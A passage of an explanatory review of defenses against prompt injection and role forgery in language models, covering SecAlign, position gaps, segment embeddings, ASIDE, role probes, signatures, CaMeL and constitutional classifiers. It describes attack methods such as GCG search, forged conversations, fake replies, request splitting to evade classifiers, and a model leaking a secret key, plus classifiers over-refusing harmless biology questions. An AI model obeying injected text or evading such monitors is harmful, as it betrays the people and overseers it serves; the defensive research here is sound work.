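|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign takes little compute to train. Training Llama-7B took two hours on four A100 graphics processors, and the method adjusts less than 0.5% of a model's weights. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by two to three points for the two models checked.

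The Mistral model had the lowest attack success rate, even though its input format separates the instruction from the data with only a space, not a reserved token. It must therefore have learned to resist attacks without relying on a delimiter, perhaps by following the first instruction or by ignoring one at the end of the data, where every training injection appeared. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SecAlign was weaker against injections at the start of the data (11.0% succeeded) than at the end (6.5%).

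### Shortcuts and gaps in position numbers

Wang and colleagues corrected the task-type shortcut in Llama-3-8B, but general sentences placed before the main instruction still made the model follow the user. The meaning of those sentences might have distracted the model, so the researchers tested the effect of distance separately. The system message instructed the model to check the user's text for a password and answer yes or no, while the user's text was written to make it begin with a different word. In one version, the researchers put blank tokens before the system's instruction. In another, they changed only the instruction's position numbers, which mark each token's place in the input. Both times, the model gradually stopped treating the system's text as an instruction as the distance grew.

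Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn early in training to give the first tokens special treatment, but see far fewer examples of chat delimiters. Training the delimiters' own vectors, in the hope of making them more distinctive, had little effect. They then turned to the position numbers, which the software assigns. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token normally has position $k+1$. They moved it to

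$$
p = k + 1 + d.
$$

With $k = 8$ and $d = 512$, the user's message starts at position 521 instead of 9. The order within each message does not change. The researchers fine-tuned the models with these gaps to adapt them to the new numbering.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model resisted after training on the original data, without the examples that corrected the task-type shortcut. The attacks come from Gandalf and TensorTrust, two online games where players try to make a model reveal or bypass a password.

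| Attack set | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, trained delimiters | Llama, gaps | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma, gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 90% | 93% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignore | 86% | 89% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gaps helped most against extraction, but slightly worsened Llama's results on one set. They made both Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B rely less on closeness to the start. On ordinary password checks, Llama's accuracy was 96–97% with gaps and 98% without them. Even with gaps, at least half of the hijacking attacks still succeeded.

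A gap makes the boundary between roles more noticeable but doesn't label each role. A token at position 521 isn't necessarily from the user, since a long system prompt also has a token there. Wang and colleagues tested one system message followed by one user message, so it is unclear how well gaps would work in a long conversation with tool results.

### A label on every token

A more direct approach is to change the vector of each token according to its source. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argued that delimiters have two weaknesses. Only a few tokens carry information about authority, so the signal may fade in a long text, and an attacker may learn to copy them. Their method adds a second learned vector to the usual one:

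$$
x_m = E^{\text{tok}}[t_m] + E^{\text{seg}}[h_m].
$$

The first term is the vector for the token $t_m$. The second is a vector that depends only on the token's source $h_m$, which can be the system, the user, outside data or the model's own output. Training adjusts the source vectors along with the rest of the model.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, used a fixed rotation instead of a learned addition. Instruction tokens keep their normal vectors. For data tokens, the model splits the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

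$$
\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} \mapsto \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -b \\ a \end{pmatrix}.
$$

Suppose the vector for the word "sell" has only two numbers, $(0.6,\ 0.2)$. For the segment method, let the source vectors be $(-0.1,\ 0.2)$ for system text and $(0.1,\ -0.3)$ for data.

| Where "sell" appears | Segment embedding | ASIDE |
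|---|---|---|
| The bakery's instructions | $(0.5,\ 0.4)$ | $(0.6,\ 0.2)$ |
| The fair's web page | $(0.7,\ -0.1)$ | $(-0.2,\ 0.6)$ |

The page's author can choose a word but not the vector that marks its source, because the software applies the change after the text arrives. A data token could still, in principle, resemble an instruction token. For example, a token whose normal vector was $(0.2,\ -0.6)$ would become $(0.6,\ 0.2)$ after rotation, the same vector as "sell" in the bakery's instructions. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, so a close match is unlikely. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe separated ASIDE's instruction and data tokens perfectly at the first layer.

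Both methods need fine-tuning but add few or no parameters to the model. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, four source vectors of 4,096 numbers each add 16,384 parameters, while ASIDE adds none.

Wu and colleagues tested segment embeddings on models with 8 and 13 billion parameters. Without any attacks in the training data, Llama-2-13B resisted 66% of familiar injections with segment embeddings and 51% with special delimiters alone. After training on attacks, both versions resisted nearly all of these, but when the researchers placed the injected text differently, the version with segment embeddings resisted 90% and the other 83%. The models remained about as useful as before or became slightly more useful.

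Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, none of which had been trained on attacks. Compared with ordinary models that had special delimiters, ASIDE lowered the average success rate of indirect injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test set and from 15.3% to 8.8% on another. On two harder sets, the rate fell from about 45% to 28% on one and 36% on the other. The success rate of direct attacks by the user fell by about nine percentage points on two test sets and three on a third. On the fourth, RuLES, direct attacks succeeded about 72% of the time with or without ASIDE.

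Zverev and colleagues also built their own version of segment embeddings and found no consistent benefit, perhaps partly because the label fades as it passes through the model's layers. In Llama-3.1-8B with segment embeddings, a probe could at first separate instructions from data perfectly, but in later layers it did about as well as on an ordinary model. The rotation remained easier to detect throughout. The disagreement with Wu and colleagues suggests that the benefit of an added vector depends on the model and how it was trained.

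### Repeating the label at every layer

If the label fades, a model can receive it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, gave each layer its own table of source vectors:

$$
x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i].
$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the vector for token $i$ as it enters layer $j$, $k_i$ is the token's privilege level, and $S_j$ is the table for that layer. The model also adds a source vector after the last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, three privilege levels require $(32+1) \times 3 \times 4096 = 405{,}504$ extra parameters, about 0.005% of the total.

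Delimiters, segment embeddings and layer-by-layer labels all stopped nearly every hand-written attack. Differences between the designs appeared under Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search that uses the model's internal calculations to find a string of tokens that makes the reply the attacker wants more likely. The table shows GCG's success rates, where "correct replies" means ordinary fine-tuning and "reply pairs" means preference training of the kind used in SecAlign.

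| Model | Training | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | Label at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Correct replies | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reply pairs | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct replies | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reply pairs | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct replies | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reply pairs | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

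Labeling tokens at every layer gave the best result in every row. Kariyappa and Suh report a 1.6 to 9.2 times improvement over the next-best method, but in the last row it is only about 1.4 times. Segment embeddings did better than delimiters on the two larger models but worse on the smallest, another sign that their benefit varies.

The search also ran for only 200 steps against the models trained on reply pairs and 50 against the others, compared with 500 in the StruQ paper. The attack was still improving as the steps increased, so a longer search would probably succeed more often.

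Most training runs took less than two hours on a machine with eight A100 processors. The models generally stayed about as useful as before. The main exception was a 4.2% decline in usefulness for Llama-3.1-8B after training on correct replies.

Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors are much larger than Llama's, so source vectors of the usual starting size barely changed them and gave weaker protection. Starting with source vectors five times larger fixed this.

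### A separate stream for each role

All these designs still put the whole conversation into one stream. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, gave each role its own stream. The conversation then resembles a table with a column for each role and a row for each moment. At every step, the model takes in a new row and can write in several columns at once. If $y_t^{(h)}$ is the token in stream $h$ at step $t$, the probability of $H$ streams is

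$$
p(y^{(1)}, \ldots, y^{(H)}) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \prod_{t=1}^{T_h} p\!\left(y_t^{(h)} \mid y_{<t}^{(1)}, \ldots, y_{<t}^{(H)}\right),
$$

where $T_h$ is the length of stream $h$. Each new token can depend on everything in earlier rows, whichever column it is in.

In such a system, the bakery's rules, the customer's messages and the fair's page would go into different columns. A forged marker on the page could not start a customer message, because everything on the page stays in the page's column. Each column also has its own position numbers, starting from zero. The first words of the system prompt and of the customer's message have the same position, so a model could not tell them apart by how close they are to the start. Wang and colleagues used position numbers to separate the roles, whereas this design removes most of the difference in position and identifies each column by a learned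 vector added to its tokens.

That vector is essentially a segment embedding, so the model still has to learn what it means. Since every column can influence the reply, the model could also correctly identify the source of the raffle line and still follow it.

Su and colleagues report better resistance to prompt injection and largely preserved task performance. Their main aim was speed, because a model with parallel streams can read, think and answer at the same time. Processing several streams together hardly slows generation, but training data is harder to obtain because few existing conversations have this form. The researchers had language models write or convert examples, then used another model to discard any in which a reply depended on words that had not yet arrived.

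### Whether models use the label

A label that users cannot type gives the model the right information, but the model can still learn one of the earlier shortcuts and ignore the label. The clearest evidence that a model does use its label comes from ASIDE. Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 examples with an injected instruction in the data and gave the injected words instruction vectors instead of the rotated ones used for data. The model followed the injections almost twice as often, even though the text was identical. However, it still obeyed some injections that had the correct data label.

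Segment embeddings also mattered less than training on attacks against one attack tested by Wu and colleagues, which adds a fake reply to the real task and then a new instruction. In models trained without attacks, it succeeded about 93% of the time with delimiters and 60% with segment embeddings. After training on attacks, it never succeeded with either.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is worse at following instructions. When the SecAlign researchers tested StruQ on a new benchmark, injections almost never worked, but the quality score of its ordinary answers fell from 50.0% to 18.9%, compared with 46.6% for SecAlign. The SEP test, which Zverev and colleagues and Kariyappa and Suh used, guards against this by placing the same extra instruction first in the instruction part and then in the data part. A model scores well only if it obeys the instruction in the first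 position and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary models with delimiters.

Look-alike markers are a harder test, since style and false structure can outweigh genuine role markers. Edelman and colleagues say that published work on role embeddings, position gaps and parallel streams did not test forged special tokens. That claim is slightly too strong for segment embeddings, because Wu and colleagues modeled their fake-reply attack on one that copies a prompt's real delimiters. The StruQ researchers tested look-alikes directly. Edelman and colleagues do not mention Kariyappa and Suh here, who included fake replies among their attacks and found that none succeeded against labels at every layer.

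These tests were easier than the forged conversations that worked on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. Most used a single exchange to tell a model with at most 13 billion parameters to print one word. A better test would put a long forged conversation inside a tool result and run it twice, once with the forged request labeled as tool output and once with it labeled as user input. If the model obeyed about equally often in both runs, the label would have no effect on whether it obeys.

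### Attackers who know the defense

StruQ defended well against hand-written look-alike delimiters but not against automated search. In one such attack, Tree-of-Attacks, a language model writes an injection, observes the result and tries again. Tree-of-Attacks succeeded 9% of the time on Llama-7B and 36% on Mistral-7B. GCG, another automated search, succeeded 58% and 56% of the time, respectively.

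StruQ's training examples used the same few attack formats for every task, while the automated attacks fitted the injection to the task. For example, when the instruction was to give directions to Hollywood, Tree-of-Attacks presented the attacker's word as a signal of arrival. These attacks take many queries to the model, about 100 per example for Tree-of-Attacks and about 256,000 for GCG. GCG also needs access to the model's internals, which is realistic for downloadable models but usually not for commercial services.

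SecAlign did much better against the same kinds of search, but that does not show it can resist other attacks. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) examines StruQ and SecAlign and describes attacks that exploit a model's architecture to break defenses based on fine-tuning. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also got past published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Low attack success rates in a defense's original paper are therefore best read as results against the attacks its designers tried.

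### Correct labels on mixed text

Even a model that always respected its labels would depend on the software to assign them correctly. This is easy for the fair's web page, which arrives through a tool. But when the bakery's owner pastes a supplier's email into a chat window and asks for a summary, the software labels the whole message as user text, including any instructions from the supplier, because the owner sent it all. The StruQ researchers limit their method to applications that supply instructions and data separately, because they doubt that chatbot users would mark which parts of their messages are instructions and which are data.

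Labels also do little to stop a jailbreak that makes no false claim. If a customer openly asks for something that safety training forbids, the user label is already correct, and the model has to refuse because of the request itself. The SecAlign paper says its method does not defend against jailbreaks and recommends combining it with detection and limits on the surrounding system.

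## Detecting impersonation and limiting what it can achieve

Even with training and source labels, a model may attribute a passage to the wrong source. But the bakery's server records the true role of every token. If it could also measure which role the model assigns to each token, it could stop the assistant when the two disagree. Someone who writes a web page can influence the roles the model assigns but can't change the server's record.

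### Comparing the recorded role with the perceived one

Edelman and colleagues built a detector on this idea using linear probes, which Ye and colleagues had used to study role confusion. They chose probes because asking the model who sent a passage was unreliable. When the forged text included a line telling the model how to answer, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0% on Gemma-4-31B and to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

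They trained the probe on artificial conversations that used a real chat template but filled each message with random tokens from the model's vocabulary. The turns came in a plausible order, with a tool result after every tool call. The probe learned to distinguish tokens in tool messages from tokens in user or assistant messages, using the activations of all the model's layers. Because random text from a tool looks the same as random text from a user, the probe could not learn the typical content of tool results and had to use whatever the model had inferred from the structure of the conversation.

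To check a tool result $m$, the server computes

$$
F(m) = \max_{t \in m} P(\text{not tool} \mid h_t),
$$

where $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. It raises a flag if $F(m)$ is above a chosen threshold. Suppose the fair's page has 800 tokens, of which 30 belong to a forged customer request. If the probe gives those 30 a score of 0.98 and the rest 0.01, the average is only 0.05, but the maximum is 0.98. Using the maximum prevents an attacker from hiding a forged request in a long, harmless page.

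The researchers tested the probe on 2,156 clean conversations and several thousand attacks on each of two models. They counted only attacks that had made the model carry out the attacker's task at least once in eight runs. On both models, the probe caught more than 99% of these attacks with no false alarms.

The new probe also did better than three alternatives at false-positive rates below 1%. One alternative used Ye and colleagues' probe design, and Edelman and colleagues chose the best of more than 100 configurations of it for each model. The other two were trained on examples of attacks. Even the one whose training attacks resembled the test attacks did worse than the new probe, which was trained without any examples of attacks.

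It is encouraging that there were no false alarms, but 2,156 conversations are too few to establish a very low rate. By a common rule of thumb, the true rate could be as high as $3/2156 \approx 0.14\%$, or 14 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, even if real conversations resembled the test ones.

The probe also cannot detect an injection that involves no impersonation. If the model correctly attributes the raffle line to the fair's page and advertises the raffle anyway, the recorded and perceived roles match. The researchers also did not test a user who poses as the developer. The probe learned only to separate tool text from user and assistant text, so the bakery would need another probe to catch a customer's forged store policy. Gupta and Tembey ran the closest existing test, which measured Systemness in injected documents. Across all attacks, Systemness had an AUC of 0.71 on Qwen3.6-35B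 and 0.77 on Gemma-4-26B, too low for automatic blocking. However, they adapted the earlier probe design, so a probe trained on random conversations might do better.

The line that had made direct questioning fail did not help attackers evade the probe. A harder test would use an attacker who searches for text that deceives the model but that the probe does not flag. If the model obeys because of the role it perceives, such text should be hard to find, since lowering the probe's score would also weaken the attack. So far, the evidence for that causal link is indirect.

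### Attacks that would have failed anyway

A detector can score well by catching attacks that the model would have resisted. Gupta and Tembey compared five methods that read a model's internal state and found this problem in two of them. PIShield, a probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones, distinguished failed attacks on Qwen3.6-35B from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.90, but successful attacks with an AUC of 0.64. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the original instruction, showed the opposite pattern, with AUCs of 0.69 for failed attacks and 0.95 for successful ones. Both patterns also appeared on Gemma.

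A likely reason is that blatant injections are easy to detect and easy to reject. The attacks also differed in wording and length, which may explain part of the gap. Gupta and Tembey also describe BASIS, a separate project whose probe detected injections perfectly but predicted which ones would succeed with an AUC of 0.71. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.95. Edelman and colleagues' result is therefore more informative because they left out attacks that never worked.

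### Probes in Anthropic's products

Anthropic already runs probes in many of its products. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, these probes check each tool result for anything resembling an injected instruction before the model can respond to it. They therefore check for signs of an attack rather than a mismatch between roles. Some products also have an "auto mode" that adds a classifier to block potentially dangerous tool calls.

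The table shows results for Opus 5 with reasoning on. The attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in the first two tests and ten in the third.

| Test | Safeguard | Successful attempts, without → with | Scenarios with a success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Probes | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Probes | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | Auto mode | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |

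Auto mode made a larger difference to the older Claude Opus 4.8, cutting successful browsing attacks from 31.5% to 0.08%. This drop can't be attributed to the probes alone, because auto mode also includes the second classifier. In the coding test, probes alone lowered the attack success rate against Claude Mythos 5 only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11.

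These rates are far below the 29.7% that Edelman and colleagues measured when they sent forged user requests to Opus 5, but the two sets of tests used different tasks and attacks, and Edelman and colleagues left the attacker's text unescaped. Anthropic reports only overall rates, so its results do not show how well the probes catch forged conversations. The probes inspect tool results, so they do not catch a customer who imitates the bakery in a chat message.

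### Code words and signatures

Other software often prevents impersonation through authentication, in which the sender proves their identity. Suppose the bakery tried three ways of authenticating its instructions to the assistant.

The simplest method is a secret code word. The developer message states that genuine instructions always contain a word such as "marzipan". The model has to keep the word secret, notice when it is missing, decide which sentences it covers, and disobey any instruction without it. Models can fail to keep a secret. In one of Gupta and Tembey's examples, Qwen3.6-35B received a prompt containing a secret key, an instruction never to reveal it, and a request to translate a document. The document contained a request for the key, and the model replied with it. A new code word for every conversation would limit the damage from a leak, but a customer could still extract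 the word and use it in the same conversation.

A digital signature keeps the secret out of the prompt. The bakery computes the signature from the instruction and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but only the bakery can produce it. If the model must check the signature, it has to either perform exact arithmetic on very long numbers or call a tool that does. The tool returns its result as text, and a customer can write a fake result saying the signature is valid. The model must then distinguish real tool results from forged ones, which is the kind of problem the signature was supposed to solve. A customer could also copy a genuine signed instruction from an earlier sale, unless the signature covers the date and the conversation.

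The bakery's server could instead check the signature before it assembles the stream. It would put correctly signed instructions in a developer message and leave everything else under the user role. Ordinary software can check a signature exactly, and persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. This would help the owner who types an instruction into the customer chat window, because the server could verify the owner and deliver the text with a developer's authority.

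| Method | What the software guarantees | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Code word | Nothing | Protect the word, check for it, and decide what it covers |
| Signature checked by the model | Outsiders cannot sign new text | Check correctly and recognize a genuine verdict |
| Signature checked by the server | Signed text gets the right role | Recognize the real role marker and follow the ranking |

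The last row describes the situation most assistants are already in. The forged requests in Edelman and colleagues' tests worked even though every tool result had the correct role, so a better check on the server would not have stopped them.

Authentication protects the bakery better when software other than the model acts on the result. For example, the checkout could reject any half-price order that lacks a valid voucher. A customer might still trick the assistant into promising a discount, but the assistant could not apply it.

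### Keeping web pages out of the plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL applies the same principle to AI agents. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed CaMeL as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

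Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose the bakery's owner asks an agent to find out when the fair will close the street and email the time to the delivery driver. A privileged model reads the owner's request and writes a short program:

1. Open the fair's page.
2. Ask the reading model to extract the closing time.
3. Look up the driver's address in the bakery's contacts.
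4. Email the time to that address.

The privileged model writes this program before anyone opens the page, and it never reads the page. The reading model does, but it has no tools and can only return a value. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. A forged request on the page for the bakery's customer list might completely deceive the reading model, but it could only change the time in the email, not add a step to the program.

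A false value can still do damage, so CaMeL also labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks these labels and allows or blocks the call. If the program had taken the driver's address from the fair's page, a policy could block the email because the address came from an untrusted source.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) distinguishes the two protections. Separating the models guarantees that only the planner determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. It does not stop untrusted text from influencing the values in those actions or the outcome of a condition. For example, if the program cancels the morning delivery when a web page lists a street closure before noon, the page's author can trigger the cancellation by posting a false time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL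 to several cooperating agents, calls this "branch steering" and does not prevent it.

Labels can also miss a web page's influence when it acts through a condition. Suppose the program sets "deliver" to yes and changes it to no only if the page reports a closure. If the page reports none, the value remains yes and keeps its trusted label, although the page determined the outcome. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this flaw, while noting that CaMeL reports strong results on AgentDojo. The paper also calls the fixed division between the models rigid. For instance, a coding agent that should follow a project's AGENTS file needs the file to influence its plan.

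CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call, so an agent may do a lot of work before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a model of every path the program could take and tests that model against rules such as "never issue a refund before the owner approves it". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and tries again. The conversion simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

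CaMeL and this extension both trust the user's prompt. That makes sense when the owner is the user and the fair's page is the threat, but not when a customer is the attacker. The privileged model reads the customer's message directly, including any forged store policy, and may write a program that grants the discount. A policy on the discount tool could still block the call, because CaMeL enforces its policies even on a corrupted plan. But many jailbreakers want only a written answer, so there may be no tool call to block.

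### Judging the answer

Another defense is to check the answer before the user receives it. A forged policy can make an answer seem authorized without changing what it contains. Since no operator can lift the most serious prohibitions, a classifier can enforce them without working out who wrote the prompt. It cannot enforce the bakery's ban on discounts this way, because a half-price offer is correct if the owner has approved it. Enforcing that ban would require a monitor that also considers the ranking, like the one OpenAI tested with IH-Challenge.

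Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Both learned from synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The system also increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

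Because the classifiers worked separately, attackers could evade them by splitting a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless, or by having the model answer in substitute words that made sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore used a classifier that judges the answer together with its prompt. To save compute, they later added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe that detects harmful content, not roles, from the model's own activations.

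Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% |
| Answer judged with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% |
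| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% |

The final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 1,700 hours of testing, no one found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

The improvement in security is less certain than the clear improvement in cost. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, that same rate would still produce one or no vulnerabilities about 12% of the time. Experts outside the paid program also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

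A dispute in June 2026 showed how hard it can be to agree on what counts as breaking such a system. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that someone had bypassed Claude Fable 5's restrictions on cyberattacks. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not bypassed its safety classifiers. An attack can get past a model's own refusals without producing anything that a classifier should block. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 the following month and found no universal attack.

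Fable 5's classifiers also interfered with legitimate work. When they flagged a biology question, the system switched to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says an August update reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests.

Some researchers have a good reason to ask questions that the classifiers block. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 lists access controls for exemptions among its protections against chemical and biological misuse. If the server grants an exemption to a verified account, researchers do not have to claim one in the prompt, and the classifier can ignore such claims.
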